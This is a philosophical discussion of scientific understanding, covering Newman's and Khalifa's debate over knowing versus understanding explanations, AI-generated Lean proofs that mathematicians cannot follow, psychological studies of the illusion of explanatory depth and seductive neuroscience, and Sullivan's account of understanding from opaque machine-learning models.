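She would therefore have to understand the explanation before she could understand it. Newman rejects the reply that she only needs to know what the sentences mean to compare explanations. He says this would be like choosing the best of several novels after taking in only their literal meaning and missing their themes.

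The argument is a problem for any theory that explains understanding in terms of evaluation, including Khalifa's. The doctor in the fever example could use the urine test only because she had worked out that a kidney infection would put bacteria in the urine and a reaction to the medicine would not. Someone who had only learned the sentence "the infection is causing the fever" could not have worked that out.

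Some comparisons require very little understanding of the explanations, though. The doctor ruled out the medicine as the cause of the fever because the patient had shivered the night before her first pill. The doctor only needed to know that causes do not come after their effects. Researchers who toss a coin to decide who gets a medicine can discover that it causes fevers without knowing how. But such tests only identify the cause, not the mechanism. To find out whether an infection raises the temperature through signals to the brain or by heating the blood directly, researchers have to understand both mechanisms well enough to see where their consequences differ.

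The circle disappears if we distinguish two meanings of "understand". Before the tests, the doctor can follow three explanations of her patient's fever, in that she sees how each would produce it, but she doesn't yet understand why the patient has a fever. She has to follow the explanations to compare them, and comparing them using the test results lets her understand why the patient is ill. Jurors likewise have to follow the prosecution's story before they can decide whether it is true.

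Two of the doctor's three explanations are false, so her grasp of those two cannot consist in knowing a correct explanation of the fever. To give this answer, the evidentialist therefore has to concede that there is a state of mind that is more than knowing what the sentences mean but less than knowing why the patient has a fever. This state looks very much like what structural theorists call grasping. The evidentialist could describe it as knowing that if the medicine were acting in a certain way, a fever would follow. But a person can know that on someone else's word, just as Bill knows that if relativity is true, muons will reach the ground.

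### The four-year-old and the aeroplane

In *EMU and inference*, Newman (2014) argues against Khalifa that knowing an explanation is not enough for understanding it. He criticizes a claim Khalifa made in 2012 and labelled EMU, for "explanatory model of understanding". The claim is that philosophers can say whatever they want to say about scientific understanding using existing ideas about explanations and how we know them.

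Newman imagines giving Khalifa's explanation of how aeroplanes fly to his four-year-old daughter. The wing is curved on top and flat underneath, so the air moves faster over the top than along the bottom. The slower air underneath presses harder, and this keeps the plane up. His daughter knows the words, can memorise the sentences, and believes them because she trusts her father. But if he asks how a hang-glider stays up, she cannot answer. His philosophy students have forgotten most of their physics and could not work out what would happen if the wing were twice as large, but they can see that the same principle keeps a hang-glider up. Newman thinks that the students understand the explanation and that his daughter merely knows it.

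Newman argues that if Khalifa counts only knowledge of propositions, he cannot explain the difference between the daughter and the students, but if he admits that the students have a further skill, he needs a theory of that skill. Newman says the skill is more than logical reasoning, because the students have to pick out which properties of an aeroplane matter and recognise them in a hang-glider.

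He thinks that even in logic, applying the rules correctly is not enough. From "not both A and B" you can infer "if A, then not B". One student accepts this because the rules allow it. Another sees that each statement excludes only the case where A and B are both true.

Khalifa replied that he had never limited the relevant abilities to logic. People also come to know explanations by interpreting experiments and judging which explanation is simplest or covers the most cases. He then argued that the students simply know more than the daughter. They know that a difference in pressure also explains why hang-gliders fly, and they know in more detail what connects the pressure to the lift. He saw Newman's theory as a "friendly elaboration" of his own.

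The problem with this reply is that Newman could tell his daughter these extra things too. However many sentences he added about hang-gliders and helicopters, she might still have nothing to say about a case he left out. Lewis Carroll made a similar point in an 1895 dialogue in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles persuades him to accept a further premise, that if the others are true then so is the conclusion, but the tortoise still does not accept the conclusion. Drawing an inference therefore takes more than accepting another statement.

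Khalifa's better reply is that knowing an explanation involves abilities, and these are reliable only if they let a person tell correct explanations from incorrect ones. The daughter cannot do this, since she would presumably have believed her father if he had said that planes hang from invisible threads.

By this standard the students may not do very well either. The explanation of flight that Newman borrowed from Khalifa is at best partial. Many aerobatic planes have wings with the same curve above and below, and they can fly upside down, because a wing that meets the air at an angle pushes some of it downwards. A simple hang-glider's wing is a single sheet of cloth, without a separate flat underside. Students who readily extend the explanation to hang-gliders make the kind of inference that Newman takes as a sign of understanding, but they don't notice that this example should make them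 doubt the part about the wing's shape. Following an explanation and evaluating it are therefore different abilities.

### Knowing how and knowing that

Newman concludes that the daughter lacks know-how. He relies on an argument from Gilbert Ryle about a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent everything he knows. The opponent can memorise and recite it all, and still play stupidly. Ryle took this to show that knowing how to do something does not consist in knowing that certain things are true. Philosophers who disagree are called intellectualists.

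Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson hold that John knows how to find coffee in New York if there is some way in which he knows he can find it. On this view, the stupid chess player may know the same propositions as the clever one, but he does not think of them in the practical way that guides a player's moves. Newman doubts that anyone can explain this practical way of thinking without appealing to abilities. John Bengson and Marc Moffett say instead that the stupid player has not mastered the concepts. Newman replies that if mastering a concept means knowing what the word for it means, Bill has mastered the concepts in the muon explanation. If it includes being able to draw the right inferences, it seems to be an ability.

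Intellectualists also have a good example in the skier who becomes paralysed. She still knows how to ski but can no longer do it, so know-how cannot simply be an ability. Newman replies that skiing needs a working body, whereas understanding an explanation takes place entirely in the mind, so anyone who knows how to derive a conclusion must be able to derive it. This reply is unconvincing, because a mathematician with a high fever may be unable to get through a proof that she knows how to give.

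He also argues that Bob* knows how to explain the muons' survival but does not know that the explanation is true, because he was lucky to have read the book he did. An intellectualist can agree, because on her view Bob* knows how to explain the muons' survival if he knows that certain steps lead to it from the theory. He may be able to see that for himself, whoever wrote the book.

Newman admits that Ryle's argument is not decisive, but whether evidence is enough does not depend on it. If the intellectualists are right, all understanding may still be some kind of knowledge, as Sliwa thinks. But Newman's daughter lacks this knowledge, although she has good reason to believe every sentence of the explanation.

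### Newman's inferential model

Newman defines knowing and understanding separately in his own theory, the inferential model. To know an explanation is to have an accurate and justified representation of what it states. To understand it, one must also connect the parts of that representation by correct inferences. Bill and the four-year-old have the representation but do not make the inferences.

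Newman takes his account of these inferences from psychology, and supposes that people represent the world with if-then rules. Some rules classify things ("if it has wings, a fuselage and engines, it is a plane") and others make predictions ("if a plane loses power, it will fall"). Two rules are coupled when one activates the other. Someone who hears that the air moves faster over the wing, and goes on to think of a difference in pressure and then of an upward force, has coupled the rules for these things, whereas someone who has only memorised the three facts has not. Experience strengthens rules that predict well and adds exceptions to rules that are too broad, so a child who learned that birds fly learns to exclude penguins.

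Newman thinks we usually make these inferences by default, without noticing, and reason more deliberately only when something unexpected happens. He treats using a whole theory to solve new problems as a further achievement that requires deliberate reasoning, and he does not expect evidentialism to account for it.

Correct inferences are not enough for understanding if they are of the wrong kind, as Khalifa pointed out with the example of a flagpole. One can correctly infer the pole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. The more specific version of the model in Newman's later chapter requires a person to identify what the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson calls generative relations, which connect what needs explaining to whatever produced it, such as by causing it or allowing it to happen. In the muon explanation, the relation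 is not causal, since the formula states only a sufficient condition. A student who thinks that the passing of time on earth causes the muon's own time to change has made the wrong inference.

The person also has to fit these relations into a schema, a pattern that can explain many different things. Newman illustrates this with the explanation that the dinosaurs ate a lot, grew enormous and became too slow to escape their predators. The same pattern would explain why giant tortoises are so slow. He calls both explanations terrible, and they show why he must also require the explanation to be correct.

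Newman combines the model with evidentialism by using Conee and Feldman's theory to explain what makes the representation justified. On the combined account, a person understands why something is so if and only if she has an accurate, justified representation of a correct explanation of it and connects its parts by correct inferences. Neither of the two fever patients from the beginning meets this standard. The woman who trusts her doctor cannot make the inferences, and the one who has read some physiology has no reason to think that an infection is responsible. EU implies that the first woman understands her fever, while a theory that requires only a grasp of the true explanation implies that the second does. It seems more plausible that each has only part of what understanding requires.

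Newman avoids over-intellectualising and circularity by no longer requiring people to compare explanations. Following a psychological theory called ACT-R, he suggests that the mind automatically selects a schema according to how useful it has been and how relevant it is to the situation. He counts the unconscious mental states involved as evidence for the explanation.

This is a generous notion of evidence. The neighbour who blames everyone's fevers on their kidneys has a schema that comes to mind very easily, and he will go on finding it useful if nobody ever tells him when he is wrong. Its apparent past success would then help justify his guess about the patient, although all he knows about her is that she has a fever.

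### Does the lucky student pass?

Newman says that on the combined account Bob* understands the muon explanation, because the account does not require knowledge. It does require justification, but by Newman's own description Bob* meets that requirement, since he has reason to trust his book. His beliefs are also true. He lacks knowledge only because he was lucky, and the definition does not exclude luck. Newman's terminology is confusing, however, because he calls an accurate, justified representation "knowledge of an explanation", which Bob* would then have.

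BB* is a bigger problem. When Newman introduces Bill, he says that Bill satisfies this condition and Bob* does not, but he later includes BB* among the conditions that make a representation justified. If both statements are right, Bob*'s representation is not justified, so he does not understand the explanation after all. The remark about Bob* may be a slip, because BB* concerns only a person's background beliefs and how she uses them, and Newman says that Bob and Bob* have the same mental states. If Bob* failed the condition, so would Bob, who is supposed to know the explanation.

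Even if Bob* satisfies BB*, the condition still requires that the explanation seem the best, which brings back the comparison Newman wanted to avoid. The simplest fix would be to drop BB*, since Newman's requirement of correct inferences already excludes the students BB* was meant to exclude.

It is also unclear why Newman requires justification but tolerates luck. In 2014 he defined knowing an explanation as representing it correctly, and did not mention justification. His reason for saying that Bob* understands is that justification hardly matters to us when we judge whether someone understands. If that is a good argument, it also applies to Alice, the schoolgirl who proves Pythagoras's theorem but has good reason to distrust her proof. Yet the combined account implies that she does not understand the theorem. Newman could defend the requirement with the example of the guessing neighbour,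 but he would then have to admit that we sometimes consider justification when we judge who understands.

### Proofs that nobody can follow

Mathematicians have recently found themselves in a position similar to that of the imaginary Bill and four-year-old. The difficulty goes back to 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions, which were too many to check by hand, so they used a computer.

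The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician had surveyed the whole proof of the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying partly on empirical evidence that the computer had worked properly, which he thought changed the idea of a proof. His worry was mainly about how they knew that four colours are enough, but one can also ask whether they understood why.

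Programs that check proofs have since made the evidence much stronger. The best known is Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write every step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how Lean's kernel, a small part of the program, starts from basic axioms and checks that the proof has no gaps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another.

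On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and would tell mathematicians a great deal about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), specialists confirmed the next day that the code proved the original hypothesis without additional unproven assumptions, and several independent programs also checked the reasoning. Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all the arguments.

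*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof was released without a paper explaining it in ordinary language. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told reporters, in remarks that appear in Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, that a mathematician who has worked through a paper line by line should end up with a deep understanding of why the result is true. He added that the computer is far pickier than he is, so a proof that passes its check will very probably satisfy him too, but he said he did not yet understand this one.

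Mathematicians have excellent evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true but understand very little about why. A structural theorist can say she would expect this, since no proof is known and so nobody has grasped how the parts of one fit together.

The evidentialist can reply that the example does not count against her view. According to EU, understanding why the hypothesis is true requires knowing an explanation of it, and checking a proof establishes only that the theorem is true. Someone who trusts Lean knows that the hypothesis is true, much as someone who reads a thermometer knows that she has a fever, but neither has thereby learned why.

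This reply depends on the idea that a proof need not be an explanation, which a simple example supports. The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2. One proof shows that the formula works for 1 and that, whenever it works for one number, it also works for the next. Another proof is to write the numbers in a row, write them backwards underneath, and notice that each of the n columns adds up to n + 1. The two rows together come to n(n + 1), so each row comes to half of that. Many people feel that only the second proof shows why the formula is true. Lean can verify both proofs, but it has no test for whether a proof is explanatory.

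A proof checker may certify a different argument from the one people are trying to understand. In September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page paper and Lean code for a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the paper "doesn't teach us much" in its present form. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge then found that the code does not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A mathematician who read the paper because Lean had verified the result could have been studying an argument that Lean never checked.

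Specialists have understood Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a proof of the theorem in Lean in eleven days, and that the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Lean's check of the proof made the theorem more certain, but there is no obvious reason to think it helped anyone understand why the theorem is true.

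To test EU itself, we need someone with excellent evidence for an explanation, not just for a theorem. The Riemann hypothesis may eventually provide such a case. Researchers who analyzed OpenAI's earlier proof of a related result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, found many familiar ideas in it, as Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). Suppose that specialists work out from Alpöge's code why the Riemann hypothesis is true. They write a summary, and Lean verifies every step. A colleague from another field reads the summary and believes it, but cannot see how any step leads to the next.

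She is in Bill's position, but one evidentialist answer is much weaker in her case than in his. An evidentialist could say that a physicist who follows the muon explanation has better evidence than Bill, because the physicist would notice a misprint in the formula. But Lean has already checked the summary for mistakes, more thoroughly than any reader could. Learning to follow the steps would give the colleague hardly any more reason to believe that they are valid, and she already has the specialists' word that they explain the theorem. Her evidence would barely improve, but she would understand far better why the hypothesis is true.

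## How people judge explanations: form, evidence and the feeling of understanding

Bill can recite the explanation of why muons reach the ground, and he has good reason to believe it. If asked how well he understood it, he might well rate his understanding highly. Psychologists have found that people often overrate their understanding in this way, and that they can be satisfied with an explanation because of its form, even if it has little evidence behind it or explains nothing.

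In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) outlines Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They then rated their understanding again.

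People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. Other researchers later calculated from two of the studies that the effect was moderate, at about half a standard deviation (a Cohen's d of 0.49). People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not fully explain the effect.

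Keil's explanation is that people know roughly what causes what and mistake this for knowing the details. A person who knows that a zipper's slider brings two rows of teeth together may not notice, until she has to write an explanation, that she doesn't know why they stay together. Participants may also be answering an easier question than the one the researchers meant to ask. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker. She wants to know which buttons to press, not how radio waves carry sound. If some participants at first rated how well they could use a zipper, those ratings may have been accurate.

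Researchers have found the illusion in children (Mills and Keil 2004, *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*) and in adults' ratings of how well they understand the consequences of government policies. Education does not always reduce it. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday things like WiFi. On Newman's account, understanding requires background beliefs, but having them can apparently also lead people to overestimate their understanding.

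It is less clear who is most prone to the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor had found in earlier studies that people overrated their understanding more on topics they felt they ought to know about. They tested this again with 255 students, who rated their understanding of events in their country's history. Some did so under time pressure while remembering patterns of dots. Neither these demands nor the desirability of the knowledge directly affected how much students overrated themselves. In an unplanned analysis, students who did worse on the memory tasks overrated themselves more, but a new experiment is needed to confirm this.

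### Explanations in place of evidence

Hempel separated asking for an explanation of something from asking for reasons to believe it. People asked for reasons to believe something often explain it instead. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked people why children fail at school and how they would prove they were right. Some described how a parent's lack of interest could lead a child to fail. Kuhn called this pseudoevidence, because it shows how the cause could work but not that it does. A comparison between the children of involved and uninvolved parents would be genuine evidence. Only 66 per cent of college-educated people and 29 per cent of the others offered any genuine evidence on this topic.

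Kuhn's participants might have been unable to tell evidence from explanation, or they might have known the difference but had no evidence to give. Brem and Rips (1995), in *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Reasoning*, tried to find out which. They asked 20 people for their opinions on 16 issues. Half the participants then said what evidence they would give to convince someone, as in Kuhn's study. The other half described the ideal evidence they would give if they could get any information they needed. Genuine evidence made up 34.8 per cent of the first group's classifiable answers and 57.6 per cent of the second group's. Many people evidently knew what good evidence looks like.

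These percentages leave out answers that were neither evidence nor pseudoevidence. The second group, who could imagine any evidence they liked, more often said they would consult experts or journals without saying what they expected to find (35 times, against 6 in the first group).

Brem and Rips then gave people ready-made evidence to judge. In one experiment, 24 undergraduates saw a single piece of support for each opinion and rated its strength, with 7 the strongest. Mere explanations averaged 4.13 and genuine evidence 3.86. The difference was only marginally significant, and it nearly disappears without the arguments that only attack rival causes, which people rated very low. In another experiment, 20 undergraduates saw all the kinds of support for each opinion on one page and could compare them. Explanations averaged 3.12 and genuine evidence 3.72, and controlled field studies received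 the highest ratings, averaging 4.66.

The samples were small and mostly students, but a later paper, *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Argument* (2000), reports four more experiments with similar results. Participants used explanations in place of missing evidence, and just mentioning a source of data could change both what they offered and how they rated it.

This is not always a mistake. As Brem and Rips point out, a causal story shows how the proposed cause could produce the effect, and someone who has to act quickly may benefit from starting with the plausible causes. They also cite a study in which people learning about electricity could not tell what would be a good experiment until they had a decent theory of how circuits work. The guessing neighbour goes wrong only when he treats his account of how kidney infections cause fevers as a reason to think that one caused this fever.

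People also use explanations to decide which of their beliefs to give up. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) reports three studies in which people who faced conflicting information consistently preferred revisions guided by an explanation of the conflict, even where standard theories of belief change do not predict them. Suppose the patient believes she has a kidney infection and then learns her urine contains no bacteria. She could simply give up the diagnosis, but she might instead decide that leftover antibiotics she took last week had cleared the bacteria. This would explain the result and could well be true, but she would need to check it before relying on it.

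### Irrelevant neuroscience

People can seldom tell from an explanation alone that the evidence for it is poor, but they might be expected to notice when it doesn't explain anything. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested this in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, using good and bad explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was that they make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some participants read versions which added that brain scans showed that circuits in the frontal lobe were involved. This addition identifies where in the brain something happens, but doesn't explain why people make the mistake.

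The researchers tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. The irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students, but not to the experts. It also made good explanations less satisfying to the experts.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that neuroscience makes explanations more appealing, but not every detail of the original result. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, ran a preregistered online study with 430 people, from teenagers without a school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Adding neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. The researchers found no significant sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones,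 perhaps because they had fewer than the 1,000 participants they had hoped for. Good explanations averaged 0.89 on a scale from −3 to 3, and bad ones 0.20. The researchers thought this gap was strikingly small, since the bad explanations only restated the findings. Even some experts gave the bad explanations 2 or 3 points.

Väth and colleagues also report ratings from 887 students who read an explanation of the curse of knowledge in a lecture course between 2008 and 2022. These students rated the good explanation higher without the neuroscience (0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2) than with it (0.28). This looks like a failure to replicate, but it comes from a single example, and in the online study ratings varied about as much between examples as between good and bad explanations.

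A meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild but highly significant effect on people's judgments. The effect was stronger for questions about how satisfied people were or how well they understood than for questions about a jury verdict or how convincing something was. Irrelevant neuroscience seems to affect people's feeling of understanding more than their decisions.

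Brain images do not seem to explain why irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more appealing. In four experiments with 385 students, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that the images added nothing to the effect of the text, as they report in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*. Jargon doesn't explain the effect either, since "brain scans" works as well as "fMRI imaging". Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, suggest that people like explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes, whatever the science. They tested this with 147 online workers and 112 undergraduates, in work that led to a 2016 journal article. Each person rated 12 explanations from six sciences. Explanations with irrelevant information from a more basic science received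 an average rating of 1.26, compared with 1.04 for those without it. The effect was clear for psychology, weaker for physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, and reversed for social science.

The quality of the explanations affected ratings more than five times as much as the extra information did. Good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. The extra information swayed the online workers more than the undergraduates, raising the workers' ratings of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99 but their ratings of good ones only from 1.71 to 1.80.

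At least one of the bad explanations may have gained from its extra sentence because readers could infer the right answer from it. The question was why male anole lizards bob their heads when other males are nearby. The good explanation was that head-bobbing is an aggressive display to defend territory. The bad one said only that the males were looking for mates and behaving as these lizards do in the mating season. The extra sentence, which was the same in both versions, said that aggressive behaviour goes with high levels of testosterone. Someone who read it after the bad explanation could guess that the lizards were being aggressive.

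Preferring explanations that mention smaller parts is also often sensible. For example, a doctor explains a fever better by including the chemical signals that connect the infection to the brain. People who learn from such cases that lower-level details tend to fill in missing steps will sometimes be pleased by those details even when they don't fill in any.

### Explanations from machines

An empty reason can also affect what people do. In 1978 Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz reported an experiment in which someone asked people at a photocopier to let her go first. When she had five pages, 60 per cent agreed if she gave no reason, 94 per cent if she said she was in a rush, and 93 per cent if she said it was because she had to make copies. When she had 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than no reason, so people seem to have accepted it only when the favour was small.

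Malin Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to software in 2019. They gave 30 people a prototype of an app that recommended food. One group got no explanation of the recommendations, a second got real explanations, and a third got explanations that conveyed no information. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a difference.

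Language models produce explanations that are much more fluent and do have content, which raises the question of whether they help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, although those answers were no more accurate. People's judgments improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to express a level of confidence that matched the model's internal probabilities.

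In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues report a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Sources give readers evidence to check, but to find an inconsistency they have to follow how the explanation fits together.

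The models in these experiments were weaker than current ones. If a model is nearly always right, people who trust its explanations will usually end up with true beliefs. But unless the explanations help them spot the remaining errors, they will believe those just as confidently. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also overrate their own knowledge, feeling that they already know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

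### The feeling of understanding and the test of it

The philosopher J. D. Trout had already argued, in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), that this feeling is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true. People, including scientists, tend to accept an explanation when it gives them a sense of understanding. Trout thinks this sense comes partly from overconfidence and partly from hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem predictable once we know it. Both biases can operate even when the explanation is wrong. He adds that many people in the history of science have felt they understood things through false theories. He concludes that the sense of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, and that it indicates real understanding only if the explanation is accurate.

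The experiments support much of this. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other features that people like in explanations whether or not those features improve them, including length and an empty label for the thing to be explained. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues from Keil's experiments that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists overestimate their understanding too. The feeling of understanding still has some value, since the people in Hopkins and colleagues' study liked good explanations much better than bad ones.

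A structural theorist can accept all this, because grasping an explanation is different from feeling that one understands it. Henk de Regt answered Trout in 2004 by defending a practical conception of understanding, which does not identify it with a feeling. Hills's list of abilities also includes nothing about how a person feels. One can test whether Bill grasps the explanation of the muons' survival by asking him to infer something he has not read, such as what would happen if the muons were slower. If he cannot say that fewer would reach the ground, he does not grasp the explanation, however sure he felt.

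Rozenblit and Keil's method is a test of this kind, and its results give some support to the structural view. When participants tried to explain a zipper, they discovered that they could not say how one step led to the next, not that they had poor evidence about zippers. The experiments on pseudoevidence found the opposite problem, in which people could say how a cause would produce its effect but had little reason to think that it did. People were therefore overconfident about their structural understanding in the first case and their evidential understanding in the second.

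However, the ratings people give after explaining something are an imprecise measure of how well they understand it. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also exposes the illusion of understanding an unrelated thing. A person who has just failed to explain a zipper may lower her rating for toilets without having learned anything about how well she understands them. Her written explanation, or whether she answered the question about the mechanism correctly, is a better measure. Even a written explanation can make someone's understanding look worse than it is, as with the man with the orrery, who can show how the planets move but cannot put it into words. Questions about new cases are fairer to him because he can answer them by turning the handle.

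An examiner can use new questions to test whether someone understands why something happens only if the examiner knows the right answers. An examiner who believed that stress and acid caused ulcers would have given full marks to a doctor who reasoned well from that theory. The examiner therefore needs evidence, but the two accounts disagree about whether the person taking the test needs it too. Experiments on confidence cannot settle that disagreement. They do show that an explanation's form can make people more confident than their evidence warrants, so people's own reports of how well they understand an explanation are unreliable.

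## Can an opaque model help people understand the world?

Users of a neural network may have excellent evidence that its answers are right, because they have checked thousands of them, and still be unable to follow how it produces them. Philosophers of science have tended to think that simple models, such as the ideal gas model, give more understanding than complicated ones, because people can see how a simple model works and what would happen if they changed part of it. If so, a scientist who replaces a simple model with a neural network gives up some understanding in return for better predictions.

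Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, denies that opacity forces this exchange on anyone. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

- People can use a simple model to understand something without knowing every detail of how the model runs.
- What they do need is evidence that connects the model to the thing they want to understand.
- A neural network hides more of its details, but its builders know enough about how it works in general for the same to be true of it.
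- So when people fail to understand something with a network, the main reason is missing evidence, not opacity.

### Coins on a checkerboard

Her example of a simple model comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know why so many neighbourhoods are racially segregated. He put two types of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races, and left some squares empty as vacant houses. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other type, the coin moves to the nearest empty square. A coin with eight neighbours moves only if at least six are of the other type. The process repeats until no coin has to move. By then the board is segregated, even though the rule allows every coin to be in a local minority.

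The model shows how segregation could arise from mild individual preferences, even if no institution imposed it. This is a how-possibly explanation: it describes a way something could happen, but nobody has yet shown that it does happen that way. The model does not establish why any actual city is segregated, because banks that refused mortgages to black families could produce much the same pattern.

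To explain actual segregation with the model, one needs evidence that people's preferences drive their moves. Nobody had such evidence when Schelling published. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. W. A. V. Clark tested the model in the early 1990s and found limited support for it. Sullivan adds that evidence like Clark's does not make the model redundant. Researchers can use a survey to find out what neighbours people want, but they need a model like Schelling's coins to see how those preferences combine to produce a divided city.

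### Which details matter

Sullivan compares the hidden details of a model to the different ways of computing a factorial. The factorial of 5 is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 120. One program might keep a running product (1, 2, 6, 24, 120). Another might use the fact that the factorial of 5 is 5 times the factorial of 4, work down to 1, and then multiply back up. A climate scientist whose model uses factorials does not need to know which program it uses. Similarly, someone who uses Schelling's model does not need to know which coin moved first, or whether the model was run with coins or on a computer.

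Sullivan accepts that we could not explain segregation with Schelling's model if all we knew about it were that scattered dots go in and clustered dots come out. But she thinks we know more than that about neural networks. Their builders choose the layers, the training data and the procedure for correcting errors, and they test the result on new cases. They can also make saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. Such a map might show that a network which seems to distinguish wolves from dogs is responding to the snow behind the wolves.

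The comparison with factorials is the weakest part of the argument. Anyone who knows what a factorial is can say what the program should output for any number, but nobody can say in general which hospital records should lead to which diagnosis. If somebody could, the hospital would have little need for a network. Schelling's rule differs from both cases because it fits into one sentence, and that sentence is most of the explanation. Knowing how engineers trained a network is more like knowing that a doctor went to a good medical school. It gives us a reason to trust her diagnosis, but it doesn't help us see how the patient became ill.

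### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan's main evidence is a comparison of three networks that she considers equally opaque. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained the first, Deep Patient, on the medical records of over 700,000 people. They then tested whether it could predict which of 78 medical problems doctors would newly diagnose in 76,214 patients in 2014. It was 15 per cent more accurate than earlier methods and did well even with schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. Joel Dudley, one of its developers, said that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

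According to Sullivan, Deep Patient shows that one can predict schizophrenia from medical records, but it doesn't show why anyone develops it. She finds a clue to what is missing in the network's trouble with diabetes without complications, which should have been easy to predict. The researchers suspected that doctors test so many people for diabetes at routine check-ups that having had the test doesn't set a patient apart. If so, the network's successes with other diseases may depend partly on which tests doctors had ordered, and those orders indicate what doctors already suspected, but not what causes the disease.

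The second network distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. Its developers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. However, they had trained it mostly on pictures of white skin, and it is unreliable on other skin. Doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous. Sullivan therefore thinks link uncertainty is low here, and the network can help doctors and patients understand why a surgeon should sample a particular mole.

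Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained the third network to predict people's sexual orientation from their faces, using photographs of white Americans from dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it correctly picked which of two people identified as gay 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Wang and Kosinski took this to support a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also relied on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan also cites other research against the theory, and concludes that the network gives us no understanding of why people differ in sexual orientation.

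The three networks are equally opaque but give different amounts of understanding, so Sullivan infers that link uncertainty explains the difference. That seems right, but opacity could also matter, because the comparison doesn't vary it. Similarly, if three plants in the same dim room grow better the more water they get, we learn that water matters but not whether more light would also help.

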